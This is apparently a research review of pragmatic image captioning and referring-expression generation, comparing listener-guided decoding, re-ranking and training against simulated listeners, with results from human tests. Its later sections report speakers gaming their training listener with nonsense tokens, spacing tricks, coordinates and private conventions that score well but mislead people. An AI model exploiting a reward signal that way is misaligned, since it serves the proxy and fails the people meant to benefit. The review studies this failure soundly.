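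A version that chose whole words gained only 3 to 4 points, reaching 60.6% and 57.6%. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues suspect that characters work better because they give the listener more decisions to influence. But the character version also used a beam search, while the word version was too slow for one and took the best word at each step. When the character version took the best character at each step instead, it scored 61.2% on the first set. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from the beam search.

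In 66% of the cases in these tests where the pragmatic caption succeeded and the literal one failed, the pragmatic caption was not among the literal speaker's 50 best. Re-ranking those 50 could not have selected it, although it might have selected another that worked.

Replications confirm the gains with neural listeners but also find that the captions become less like ordinary ones. Schüz, Han and Zarrieß (2021), in *Diversity as a By-Product*, ran both methods on COCO, choosing whole words, and used a separate image-retrieval network as the evaluating listener. With two distractors, the network found the target 68% of the time from plain captions, 82% with incremental RSA at α = 5, 90% with emitter-suppressor decoding at w = 0.7, and 67% from human captions. The people who wrote those captions had not seen the distractors, so the last figure is weak evidence about human skill. At the same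 settings, overlap with human captions, as measured by the standard CIDEr score, fell by 19% for incremental RSA and 62% for emitter-suppressor decoding. Some drop is natural when a caption has to mention unusual details, but Schüz and colleagues also noticed more ungrammatical sentences with the emitter-suppressor method.

The gains are smaller when the speaker has learned from descriptions that people wrote to single out an object. *Decoupling Pragmatics* (Schüz and Zarrieß, 2021) applied the two methods to such a speaker, using objects within a single photograph. At the best settings, a neural comprehension model located the object 3 to 5.5 percentage points more often, depending on the test set. In the chair and aircraft experiments, too, consulting the listener helped less when the baseline was stronger. The two human tests of word-by-word methods both used a context-blind baseline,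 so part of their gains may come simply from information about the distractors.

### Why the best-scoring caption can be a bad one

The "sidecar" example has a counterpart in a real language model. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracted a small language model's log-probabilities from a large one's to improve the large model's text. In one example, the token with the largest difference was "NetMessage", which made no sense there. The large model gave it a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower.

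Captioners learn from ordinary captions, where it hardly matters whether a word's probability is one in a million or one in a billion, so training does little to make such tiny probabilities accurate. The ratio of two of them is therefore mostly noise, and a search through 20,000 words at every step will find the words for which the noise is largest.

The speaker's bias toward fluent text can't correct this when w is high, because the subtraction removes it. If a word is equally probable for both images, its emitter-suppressor score is (1 − w) times its log-probability. At w = 1 the score is zero for every such word, however common or rare. "Of" and "the" have no advantage over gibberish, and a word that is slightly more likely for the target scores higher than all of them. An odd word also affects the words after it, because the captioner must continue from a phrase unlike anything in its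 training data.

Vedantam and colleagues saw these failures in their own output, where some bird descriptions contained "green green green". The emitter-suppressor score adds up the evidence for the target without limit, so it can keep rewarding a distinctive word even when repeating it gives the listener no new information. When they replaced a similar distractor with a random one, a caption for a man on a motorcycle began "Biker biker biker biker". A random distractor makes many words look distinctive, even though a plain caption would have been enough.

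Li and colleagues avoid the problem by ruling out any token less than a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works with recent vision-language models. To stop a model mentioning objects that are not in the image, it subtracts the word scores for a second image, deliberately chosen to be very different. As a safeguard, it skips the subtraction wherever the two images lead to nearly the same predictions, which leaves most of the grammar unchanged.

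Fluent captions can also be false. One of Vedantam and colleagues' captions described a stop sign as a police officer directing traffic. Nie, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2020), in *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning*, used incremental RSA to separate groups of images, and found that captions often mentioned features that the target lacked but other images in its group had. A caption scores well with the listener if it points to the right image or group, and a false detail can help it do that if the detail fits the alternatives even less well.

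### Ten near-identical photographs

Fried and colleagues tested all three methods on human listeners, using the same captioner as the speaker each time. The photographs came from ImageCoDe, which contains sets of ten very similar images. They left out its sets of video frames because current models could barely tell the frames apart. For each of 100 sets, three Mechanical Turk workers read one caption, chose the image it described and rated the caption's fluency from 1 to 5. A random choice would be right 10% of the time.

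They set w in two ways. The first was to automatically choose the value that gave the highest success with ALBEF, a neural evaluating listener they had trained on human descriptions of other ImageCoDe sets. The second, used only for the two older methods, was to choose the value that matched those methods' fluency to PICL's. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model, here GPT-2, assigns a text low probability.

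| Source of the caption | How w was set | Success with ALBEF | Success with people | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 74.2% | 81.7% | 4.76 |
| Context-blind speaker | – | 54.2% | 48.7% | 4.80 |
| Incremental RSA | ALBEF's success | 64.3% | 50.7% | 2.87 |
| Emitter-suppressor | ALBEF's success | 77.5% | 54.0% | 3.59 |
| PICL | ALBEF's success | 77.3% | 65.7% | 4.07 |
| Incremental RSA | PICL's perplexity | 62.9% | 53.3% | 4.23 |
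| Emitter-suppressor | PICL's perplexity | 73.2% | 63.7% | 4.54 |

With w set automatically, the workers' success rate was 11.7 points higher with PICL than with emitter-suppressor decoding, and 15 points higher than with incremental RSA. ALBEF did equally well with PICL and emitter-suppressor decoding, so its results did not predict the first difference. Emitter-suppressor captions had an average perplexity of 4,094, compared with 380 for PICL captions and 138 for human-written ones, and the workers evidently could not understand many of them.

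PICL's advantage over emitter-suppressor decoding mostly disappeared once Fried and colleagues controlled the fluency of the emitter-suppressor captions. Those captions' success with people rose by almost 10 points, to within 2 points of PICL, and the workers rated them as more fluent. Each figure rests on 300 judgements, so a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. A derived listener can evidently work about as well as a separate one if something else constrains w. This test used a perplexity target taken from PICL, but a fixed perplexity limit might work just as well, since perplexity closely followed the workers' fluency ratings across the systems.

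Decoding with a separate listener remains stable at a high w for at least two reasons. CLIP was trained on different data and for a different task, so it usually won't give a high score to a word that the captioner wrongly links to the target. PICL also uses CLIP to score only continuations that the captioner gives a high probability, which excludes words like "sidecar". Emitter-suppressor decoding, as Vedantam and colleagues defined it, has no such filter. The experiment doesn't show how much of PICL's stability comes from CLIP and how much from the shortlist.

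As a listener, CLIP picked the right photograph only 47.8% of the time when given descriptions that people had written. PICL's captions still raised people's success at picking the right photograph by 17 points over the context-blind speaker's. For one set of library photographs, the context-blind speaker wrote "A bookshelf full of books in a library", and PICL wrote "A wall of books in a library blurred by lights." Captions written by people did better by another 16 points, although ImageCoDe had kept only those that another person had already used to pick the right photograph.

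Fried and colleagues also compared word-by-word scoring directly with re-ranking, using CLIP as the listener in both cases. ALBEF found the target 77.3% of the time when CLIP scored partial captions, 65.4% when CLIP only re-ranked finished ones, and 57.5% when CLIP scored partial captions without access to the distractors. The 12-point gain over re-ranking is the most direct evidence for the word-by-word approach, but they ran this comparison only with ALBEF, which had overrated emitter-suppressor captions.

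### What each method costs

Emitter-suppressor decoding needs no extra model or further training. At each step, the captioner makes one prediction for the target and one for each distractor, for every partial sentence in the beam. With one distractor and a beam of ten, that is 20 predictions per word. Re-ranking 100 samples takes 100 predictions per word, not counting the listener's scoring. The advantage shrinks as distractors are added, and with nine, the beam search also takes 100 predictions per word.

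Incremental RSA needs the same predictions, plus a Bayesian update for every option. Working with characters keeps each update small but multiplies the number of steps. In *Decoding, Fast and Slow*, Zarrieß, Buschmeier and colleagues (2021) reduced the work by consulting the listener only at the first letter of each word and letting the captioner finish the word alone. In their replication on COCO, with two distractors and a neural evaluating listener, the success rate was 54.1% for the literal speaker, 70.4% when the listener was consulted at every character and 66.9% when it was consulted only at first letters.

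Zarrieß and colleagues found that consulting the listener only at the first letter of each word took less computation than consulting it at every character and also produced better English. Consulting it at every character produced 72 different words that never appeared in the training captions, such as "hornes" for horses, and reduced overlap with human captions by 38%. Consulting it only at first letters produced eight such words and reduced the overlap by 22%, while keeping about four-fifths of the gain in success.

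PICL needs the most computation of the three because CLIP has to score partial captions at every step. Checking the whole vocabulary each time would be infeasible, so the captioner proposes 256 partial captions, CLIP scores them, and PICL keeps the best 16. A caption that takes ten steps needs 2,560 CLIP evaluations, compared with 100 for re-ranking 100 finished sentences.

A system can avoid these drawbacks when it speaks by consulting the listener during training instead. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained vision-language models with a simulated listener that estimates where a person would look after each word. People's success rate rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, while the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0.

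## Can a speaker learn to be informative without simulating a listener each time it speaks?

Training can replace much of the reasoning that a pragmatic speaker does each time it speaks, but in tests with people it has not usually replaced all of it. Two studies used a listener both to train the speaker and to re-rank its finished sentences. Training with a listener improved people's success in seven of eight comparisons, and re-ranking did even better in seven of eight.

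### What training saves and what it needs

A speaker that has learned which words set a target apart can write a sentence in one pass, without generating samples to re-rank. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, call this amortization, because the speaker simulates a listener during training and reuses what it learned each time it speaks. In their timing tests, an amortized speaker was about as fast as a context-blind one, while a speaker that re-ranked only five samples took much longer.

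The two approaches also need different data. Examples of people distinguishing targets from distractors are scarce, but Andreas and Klein showed that a re-ranking speaker can learn from ordinary captions instead. The amortized speaker needs displays with distractors and a listener trained on people's descriptions, but it is not itself trained to match people's wording. McDowell and Goodman (2019) found in *Learning from Omission* that pragmatic reasoning during training also made listener models more accurate, especially when data were sparse and the language was complex.

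Explicit reasoning is more flexible because an engineer can give a re-ranking speaker a different listener or a new listener weight without retraining it, while a trained speaker keeps the behavior it learned with one listener. But Luo and Shakhnarovich note that a trained speaker can describe an object in a photograph without a list of the other objects a listener might choose, which a re-ranking speaker needs.

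### Learning from contrastive examples

Ordinary training raises P_S(u | t), the probability that the speaker gives to a person's description u of the target t. It does nothing to stop the speaker from giving the same description to the object next to it. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, changed the training objective to penalise this:

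loss = −log [ P_S(u | t) / Σ P_S(u | t′) ]

The sum runs over every object t′ in the photograph, including the target. If every object is equally likely to be the target, the fraction is the listener that Cohn-Gordon and colleagues derived from a captioner with Bayes' rule. Here this listener is used only during training, on descriptions that people wrote. The method is called maximum mutual information (MMI) training because lowering the loss raises how much information descriptions and objects carry about each other.

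For most of their experiments, Mao and colleagues used a cheaper version that compares the target with one distractor d at a time:

loss = −log P_S(u | t) + λ · max(0, M − log P_S(u | t) + log P_S(u | d))

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and M is the margin by which a phrase's log probability for the target must exceed its log probability for another object to avoid the penalty. Suppose a person wrote "the girl in pink", and the speaker gives that phrase a probability of 0.010 for the target and 0.008 for another girl. The logarithms differ by 0.22, so with M at 1 the penalty is 0.78 times λ. The penalty disappears once the phrase is 2.7 times as probable for the target as for the other girl. The emitter-suppressor score from the previous section rewards a larger ratio without limit, but this loss stops rewarding it at the margin. The loss's first term keeps the speaker's wording close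 to what people wrote.

The speaker learned more from contrastive training when the distractors were similar to the target. Mao and colleagues used the trained model in reverse, to locate objects from people's descriptions. On one validation set, it found 65.4% of the objects after ordinary training and 67.7% after contrastive training with any other object as the distractor. When the distractor belonged to the same category as the target, it found 69.9%, about twice the gain over ordinary training.

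Mechanical Turk workers compared machine-written descriptions of 1,000 objects with descriptions written by people. They judged the machine's description at least as good in 20.4% of cases after contrastive training and 15.9% after ordinary training. The test measured which description workers preferred, not how often people could find the object from it.

The contrastive captioner in Andreas and Klein's clip-art game used this kind of training. With human listeners, it gained 5 points over S0, while re-ranking gained 17. It might have done better if trained on harder examples than random distractors.

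### Putting a listener into the training

A speaker can also learn from a listener's response to its own sentences. *A Joint Speaker-Listener-Reinforcer Model for Referring Expressions* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2016) trains a speaker together with a listener, which learns to match expressions to objects, and a reinforcer, which learns to predict whether an expression fits an object. The reinforcer's score, between 0 and 1, is the speaker's reward.

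The speaker still learns from people's expressions with a contrastive loss like that of Mao and colleagues. It shares its word representations with the listener and receives the listener's representation of the target as an extra input. The speaker also generates its own expressions during training, which makes those with a high reward more probable. After training, it can describe a new object without a listener interpreting its words.

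Luo and Shakhnarovich made a more direct comparison by using the same kind of listener in two ways. They trained the listener on people's expressions and then froze it. One speaker learned from the listener's errors, while another system used the listener to re-rank 100 samples. For the trained speaker, they gave the listener the speaker's probabilities for each word instead of a single chosen word, so that the error could pass back through the listener and adjust the speaker. They also kept some training on people's expressions, because a speaker guided only by the listener could drift towards wording that people do not understand.

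In both studies, people had to click on the described object in photographs from RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, two collections of expressions that people wrote in a reference game. Players of RefCOCO+ could not use location words such as "left". Each collection has one test set for descriptions of people and one for descriptions of other objects.

| Study | Speaker | RefCOCO, people | RefCOCO, other objects | RefCOCO+, people | RefCOCO+, other objects |
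|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shakhnarovich | Contrastive training | 53% | 61% | 39% | 35% |
| | Listener in training | 62% | 68% | 46% | 25% |
| | Listener re-ranks samples | 66% | 75% | 43% | 47% |
| Yu and colleagues | Contrastive training | 68.8% | 75.5% | 53.6% | 47.9% |
| | Plus listener and reinforcer in training | 74.1% | 76.4% | 56.9% | 53.2% |
| | Plus re-ranking | 77.0% | 78.1% | 58.9% | 58.2% |

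Luo and Shakhnarovich counted a success only if two people both clicked on the right object, so their figures are not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues. Within their study, re-ranking beat training with the listener by an average of 7.5 points. Most of that gap comes from the last column, where training with the listener reduced success to 10 points below the baseline. On the other three sets, the average gap is less than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance with 100 photographs per set.

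In the study by Yu and colleagues, adding the listener and the reinforcer to training raised success by 1 to 5 points, and re-ranking then added another 2 to 5. The speaker had therefore not learned everything that a listener could contribute. But some of the extra gain may have come from coordinating the expressions, because Yu and colleagues re-ranked them for all the objects in a photograph together and penalised giving two objects the same one.

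### Copying a pragmatic speaker

When good contrastive examples are scarce, a pragmatic speaker can generate them. Andreas and Klein used theirs to describe randomly chosen pairs of training scenes, then trained a new network, the "compiled speaker," to produce the same sentences in one pass with both scenes as input.

The compiled speaker learned little about being informative. On the development pairs, people found the target 69% of the time with the compiled speaker, 66% with S0 and 83% with explicit reasoning. The 3-point gain over S0 was not statistically significant. The compiled speaker did better than S0 when the scenes differed in two objects (72% against 66%) or three (80% against 70%), and the two did about equally well when the scenes differed in four. When the scenes differed in only one object, the compiled speaker's success rate was 44%, below both S0 and chance, while explicit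 reasoning reached 64%.

Andreas and Klein offer two possible explanations. A shallow neural network may be unable to approximate the reasoning procedure, or the randomly paired training scenes may have been too easy. Random scenes usually differ in many ways, so an ordinary caption is often enough to tell them apart. Training on the pragmatic speaker's sentences for such pairs would then teach the network little about what to say when only one object differs.

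The breakdown by difficulty fits the explanation about easy pairs, as does the benefit that Mao and colleagues found from similar distractors. But the breakdown does not rule out the other explanation. Training the same network on hard pairs would distinguish between the two explanations, but Andreas and Klein did not report such a test.

### Training against a fixed listener

White and colleagues skipped the step of generating examples and trained their speaker on the RSA objective itself. The speaker receives the target and the distractors and produces an utterance u. A fixed internal listener, L0, then determines the loss:

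loss(u) = −log L0(t | u) + C(u)

This is the negative of the quantity that S1 is designed to maximise in RSA. Computing the training loss requires only the utterance the speaker has just produced, whereas S1 has to compare u with every alternative.

In the earlier example with squares and circles, if the target is the blue circle and there are no costs, "circle" has a loss of 0. "Blue" has a loss of 0.69, because L0 picks the blue circle only half the time when it hears that word. A speaker that uses each word half the time has an average loss of 0.35. Training lowers this by making "circle" more probable, until the speaker always says it, as S1 does when α is very large. If the target is the blue square, "blue" and "square" both have a loss of 0.69, so training can't lower the loss unless the speaker can say "blue square".

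White and colleagues tested the method on two reference games, each with three candidates, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. ShapeWorld shows computer-generated shapes in various colours, and a listener may need to know the shape, the colour or both to identify the target. The other game uses Monroe and colleagues' colour patches and the messages people wrote about them. The listeners used for evaluation were all neural networks, trained on data that was not used to train the speaker or its internal listener.

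The context-blind speaker succeeded 73% of the time in ShapeWorld and 67% with the colour patches. A literal speaker that saw the distractors did somewhat better, and speakers with a communicative objective did better still. In ShapeWorld, where the vocabulary has only 15 words, White and colleagues could also run exact RSA, which tries every possible utterance. The amortized speaker performed about as well as re-ranking, and both came close to exact RSA. With the colour patches, exact RSA was infeasible, and the amortized speaker had the highest success rate, 94%.

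The amortized speaker also gave more or less detail depending on the display. In ShapeWorld, like exact RSA, it used longer utterances when the listener needed both colour and shape to identify the target. Re-ranking showed this pattern less clearly, perhaps because its five candidates came from a speaker that ignored the distractors.

The kind of feedback a speaker got in training made a large difference to how well it learned. White and colleagues trained another speaker with the same architecture by trial and error, with a reward of 1 if the listener picked the target and 0 if not. This speaker did no better than the context-blind speaker in ShapeWorld and failed to learn with the colour patches. The amortized speaker instead had access to the listener's inner workings, so training could trace the listener's error back to each word. The compiled speaker also got word-by-word feedback,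 but only on how well it copied a sentence, and most words in a sentence like "mike is holding a baseball bat" don't help distinguish the scenes.

This makes Andreas and Klein's explanation about shallow networks less persuasive, since the amortized speaker was also a small network. However, shapes and colour patches are much simpler than clip-art scenes, and White and colleagues did not test any speaker with people. A language model trained on people's messages also assigned the amortized speaker's wording a lower probability than any literal speaker's, so the 94% may not hold for human listeners.

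### Why a redundant colour word can help

A penalty for each word discourages a speaker from adding words that rule nothing out. Yet people often add them, which linguists call overmodification. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which speakers mentioned colour in 79% of displays where size alone identified the target, but mentioned size in only 7% of displays where colour alone was enough.

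Suppose the target is a small blue pin, next to a big blue pin and a big red one. If words are either true or false of an object, "small" is enough for L0 to identify the target, and "blue" adds nothing. Degen and colleagues instead let a word fit an object to a degree between 0 and 1. "Small" is vague, so they give it a value of 0.8 for the small pin and 0.2 for the big ones. Colour words are more reliable, so they get 0.99 for the right colour and 0.01 for the wrong one. The value of a phrase is the product of the values of its words.

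| Object | "small" | "blue" | "small blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue pin (target) | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.792 |
| Big blue pin | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.198 |
| Big red pin | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.99 | 0.992 |
| L0's probability for the target | 67% | 50% | 80% |

After "small", L0 still gives each of the big pins a probability of 17%. Adding "blue" all but eliminates the red one, and the target's share rises from 67% to 80%. (Degen and colleagues' own table has 48% and 50%, which match a calculation that exponentiates each value before dividing. The longer phrase wins either way.)

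The same arithmetic explains why people add colour more often than size. If the target is the big red pin, "red" alone gives it a probability of 98.0%, and "big red" raises this only to 98.8%. The arithmetic also explains why people mention colour more in varied scenes. If both big pins were blue, "small" and "small blue" would each give the small pin a probability of 67%, because "blue" would fit every pin equally well.

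Whether a word is redundant therefore depends on the listener. "Blue" is unnecessary if the listener never misjudges size, but it can prevent a mistake if the listener sometimes does. A speaker with an internal listener can work out when the extra word is worth including, while a literal speaker has to learn to include it from its examples.

### Colour words with and without a simulated listener

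*Color Overmodification Emerges from Data-Driven Learning and Pragmatic Reasoning* (Fang, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) compares an RSA speaker with a literal speaker in ShapeWorld games with six colours and four shapes. The RSA speaker scores every possible utterance with an internal listener, subtracts 0.01 per word, and sends the best. The literal speaker takes all three images as input and generates an utterance in one pass. The training examples always used the shortest utterance that identified the target, so the data contained no systematic overmodification.

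When a separate neural listener evaluated the speakers, the RSA speaker succeeded 94% of the time and the literal speaker 93%. Their success rates were nearly the same, 90.4% and 90.3%, when the listener needed both the colour and the shape. When shape alone was enough, the RSA speaker succeeded 87.6% of the time and the literal speaker 85.3%, and the RSA speaker added a redundant colour far more often.

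The RSA speaker added colour most often for ellipses, the shape for which its internal listener had the lowest confidence, and least often for grey objects, the colour for which the listener had the lowest confidence. The arithmetic with the pins predicts this pattern. At a cost of 0.01, adding "blue" to "small" is well worthwhile because it raises the logarithm of L0's probability by 0.18, while adding "big" to "red" is not because it raises the logarithm by only 0.007.

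In another experiment, Fang and colleagues reduced each object's colour to a single pixel and retrained both speakers. The RSA speaker then used fewer redundant colour words, which makes sense because its listener had become much less certain about colours. The literal speaker used more of them. It had learned to choose words based on the display, but its training didn't connect those words to a listener's difficulties.

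The 2-point advantage when shape alone was enough is weak evidence that explicit reasoning helps in general. Fang and colleagues divided the training games into 11 equal parts and used one for the literal speaker but nine for the RSA speaker's internal listener, which averages nine networks. The extra data might account for the difference. The literal speaker also learned from its examples to leave out redundant colours, whereas people's descriptions would have contained many. A person who can reliably tell an ellipse from a circle would gain little accuracy from the colour word, although the word might help them find the shape faster.

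### When is training enough?

On present evidence, a speaker that has learned from context can match one that simulates a listener when a few simple features distinguish the objects and its training has covered the same kinds of display. Both conditions held for ShapeWorld and the colour patches, where only neural listeners judged the speakers. With photographs and human listeners, simulating a listener while speaking has usually still helped. *Referring Expression Generation in Visually Grounded Dialogue with Discourse-aware Comprehension Guiding* (Willemsen and Skantze, 2024) found the same for expressions within a conversation about images. In its human evaluation, re-ranked expressions led to the right image more often than expressions the speaker produced by choosing the most likely word at each step.

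Unfamiliar displays are a harder test. White and colleagues removed one colour, one shape or five colour-shape combinations from the training games and used them as the targets in testing. The literal speaker that saw the distractors did poorly, which suggests it had mostly memorised what to say in familiar displays. Exact RSA did best. The amortized speaker came second, ahead of re-ranking, perhaps because re-ranking depends on a literal speaker to produce the right candidate sentences.

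White and colleagues propose a speaker that normally answers in one pass and returns to explicit reasoning when a situation is new. No such speaker was built in these studies, but Yu and colleagues' best system also combined the two approaches, by training with a listener and then re-ranking. Results from the human tests support using both when the extra computation is practical.

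## Why do simulated listeners overrate what people will understand?

A pragmatic speaker chooses the description that its internal listener scores highest, and the highest scores tend to be the ones most inflated by error. The chosen description's score is therefore too high on average, even if the listener's scores are accurate on average across all the candidates. Training a speaker with a listener can make this overestimate worse, because the speaker gets thousands of chances to find wording that the listener scores too highly. In the worst cases below, speakers that succeeded more than 90% of the time with their training listener did about as well as chance with people or with a new network.

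### The best-looking sentence is partly lucky

Suppose a speaker samples ten sentences, and 70% of people would find the target from any one of them. The internal listener estimates this percentage for each sentence, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of the ten errors will be about 1.54 standard deviations above zero on average, or about 15 points. The speaker picks the sentence with the highest estimate, which will be about 85% on average, even though only 70% of people would understand it.

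Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example with three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

When the sentences really do differ, choosing the best-scoring one helps people too, but by less than the scores suggest. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much less for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. Their formula carries over to re-ranking. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true success rates, e the standard deviation of the listener's errors, and κ the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with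 the average candidate,

apparent gain = κ · √(s² + e²)

real gain = apparent gain · s² / (s² + e²)

The table applies this to candidates that average 70%, with e at 10 points.

| Candidates | s | Listener's estimate for the winner | People's success with the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 points | 85% | 70% |
| 10 | 5 points | 87% | 73% |
| 100 | 5 points | 98% | 76% |
| 10 | 10 points | 92% | 81% |

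With s at 5 points, going from ten candidates to 100 adds 11 points to the listener's estimate and only 2 to people's success.

If a simulated listener overrates every sentence for a display by 10 points, the choice of sentence doesn't change. The choice depends on how well the listener ranks the sentences for a single display, and good overall accuracy does not guarantee a good ranking. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this point about language models that grade answers. In one example, the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four the top mark, so the choice is random and the average quality is 0.74. A listener could likewise earn a good accuracy score by doing well on easy displays, and still be poor at choosing between two sentences for a hard one.

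In Hu and Tang's experiments, most of the error came from the test being small. The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16-item test that selected them than on new items, but this gap fell to 1 to 5 points when the test had 256 items. A neural listener's errors do not average out in this way, because the listener gives the same sentence the same wrong score every time.

### Training finds the listener's errors

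Re-ranking can exploit a simulated listener's error only if one of the sampled sentences happens to trigger it, whereas a speaker in training can learn to trigger it in every game. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared re-ranking with reinforcement learning for language models, using one model's score as the reward and a "gold" model's score as a stand-in for the truth. The two scores diverged under both methods. They diverged more slowly under reinforcement learning for a given distance from the original model, but training can move much farther from that model than re-ranking a limited number of samples can.

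Making a simulated listener accurate on ordinary language does little to prevent it from overrating what people will understand. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model of treatment outcomes that is accurate on past data. The treatment that the model rates highest has no real benefit and comes from a region where past data were sparse. For a listener, the sparse region is all the strings that people never write.

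Speakers based on modern vision-language models also learn to produce text that helps a simulated listener but not people. Wright and Suhr trained one speaker with a listener that guessed a location after every word, and rewarded each word that brought the guess closer to the target. The speaker put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, and sometimes put spaces inside words. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target. With a separate neural listener, the speaker's success rate rose from 45.7% to 52.1% after training, but with people it went from 75.2% to 73.9%. People heard the descriptions through a speech synthesiser, and the broken words affected its pronunciation, which may account for some of the difference. Another of their speakers occasionally gave coordinates instead of a description, which the training listener could interpret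 but people could not.

### One listener as judge and as trainer

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested how much it matters whether the listener learns along with the speaker, and whether the reward can change the speaker's language or only its choice of sentence. They used the same clip-art scenes as Andreas and Klein, but gave their networks the images instead of lists of objects.

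They used two training listeners. The joint listener learned alongside the speaker, so each could adapt to the other. The fixed listener learned beforehand from human-written captions and did not change afterwards. For each target, it learned from the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions.

Most of the speakers started from a context-blind captioner and used the listener's choices as a reward in one of these ways:

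- **Reward fine-tuning** adjusts the captioner itself to earn more reward. A penalty, known as a KL penalty, discourages it from moving its word probabilities far from the original ones.
- **Multi-task learning** also adjusts the captioner, but keeps training it on human captions at the same time.
- **Learned re-ranking** leaves the captioner alone. It draws 20 captions and learns which one to send.

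Lazaridou and colleagues built two kinds of re-ranker. The "noisy channel" re-ranker is a pragmatic speaker that learns its own internal listener from the rewards and combines that listener's score with the captioner's. The "product of experts" re-ranker learns to directly score how well a caption suits a pair of images.

The table gives success rates on difficult pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figures for people come from 400 judgements per speaker, so each has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

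| Speaker | Trained with joint listener: joint | Fixed | People | Trained with fixed listener: fixed | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward | 77% | 73% | 78% | – | – |
| Reward fine-tuning, with penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Multi-task learning | 94% | 71% | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Product of experts | 92% | 81% | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% | 88% | 87% |

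The joint listener's scores predicted people's scores poorly. It scored highest with the multi-task speaker, at 94%, but people with the same speaker found the target only 71% of the time. The gap was largest for a speaker that learned from reward alone, without human captions, using a vocabulary of 100 arbitrary symbols. That speaker reached 98% with its joint listener and 50% with people.

For speakers trained with the joint listener, the fixed listener's scores were close to people's, averaging only 1.5 points higher across the four speakers. When the fixed listener also supplied the training reward, the average gap grew to 6.5 points, and the gap for the multi-task speaker grew from zero to 12. Speakers trained on its rewards picked up its errors as well as its knowledge of English.

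In three of the four cases, people still did better when training used the fixed listener rather than the joint one. Whether a method changed the captioner or re-ranked its output made a larger difference. With the fixed listener, changing the captioner through fine-tuning or multi-task learning left people's success at 75% and 68%, below the 78% for the captioner without any reward, while the two re-rankers raised it to 86% and 87%. A re-ranker can only send sentences that an ordinary captioner would write, so it can exploit fewer of the listener's errors. Better candidates also help. People's success reached 93% when the product-of-experts re-ranker was trained with the joint listener and chose among captions written by people.

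### Three kinds of drift

Language drift occurs when a trained speaker's wording moves away from ordinary usage while the listener it was trained with still interprets it correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish structural, semantic and pragmatic drift.

Structural drift is a loss of grammar. Without the KL penalty, reward fine-tuning produced a sentence that began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A language model can detect this drift because it gives such strings a very low probability. The average log-probability was −442 for this speaker's messages and about −9 for the original captioner's. The penalty kept the sentences close to English, raising the average to −12 and people's success from 62% to 69%. However, it did not make the messages more useful to people than the original captions.

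In semantic drift, a word changes its meaning while the sentence stays grammatical. The product-of-experts re-ranker described a tent on the ground with "the tent is in the tree", apparently because it had come to use "tree" for the ground. To detect this, Lazaridou and colleagues measured the probability that a captioning model assigned to each sentence given the target image.

Pragmatic drift can occur even when a sentence is fluent and true. In one game the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person could only guess which image was meant, but the joint listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two networks had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or the brightness of the pixels.

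Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether this kind of drift could happen without the others by making the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target. When training changed only the re-ranker, success was 88% with the joint listener and 92% with people. When training also changed both players' vision networks, success rose to 96% with the joint listener and fell to 88% with people, even though the captions were still all human-written. Measures of grammar or accuracy that use only the sentence and the target cannot detect this kind of drift, so Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it from the gap between the joint listener's success and people's.

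### Why a listener can be confident about nonsense

A fixed listener can't develop private conventions with the speaker because it doesn't learn during the games. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that this largely prevents semantic drift, but that a speaker can still exploit statistical anomalies in the listener's behaviour. *Calibrate your listeners!* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) identified one such anomaly and tested a remedy.

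They trained speakers on ShapeWorld games with three images, against a fixed neural listener, as White and colleagues had done. One speaker could use only the 15 tokens in the ShapeWorld vocabulary, while another could use the language model GPT-2's roughly 51,000 tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. Both then played new games with their training listener and with listeners they had not trained with.

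| Speaker's vocabulary | Success with training listener | Success with new listeners | Share of tokens from ShapeWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Chance is 33%, so the new listeners got almost no information from the second speaker's messages. Testing the speaker on new games with only the listener it had trained with would not have revealed the problem, because it did very well on those.

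The training listener had learned only from descriptions of coloured shapes. When it received a string of unrelated tokens, it was nearly certain of one image, although it should have given each a probability of about a third. It was badly calibrated outside its training data, meaning that its confidence didn't match how often it was right. If it gives the target a probability of 98% after a nonsense string, the speaker earns as much reward as it would for "blue circle". With 51,000 tokens to choose from, the speaker can find far more nonsense strings than sensible ones.

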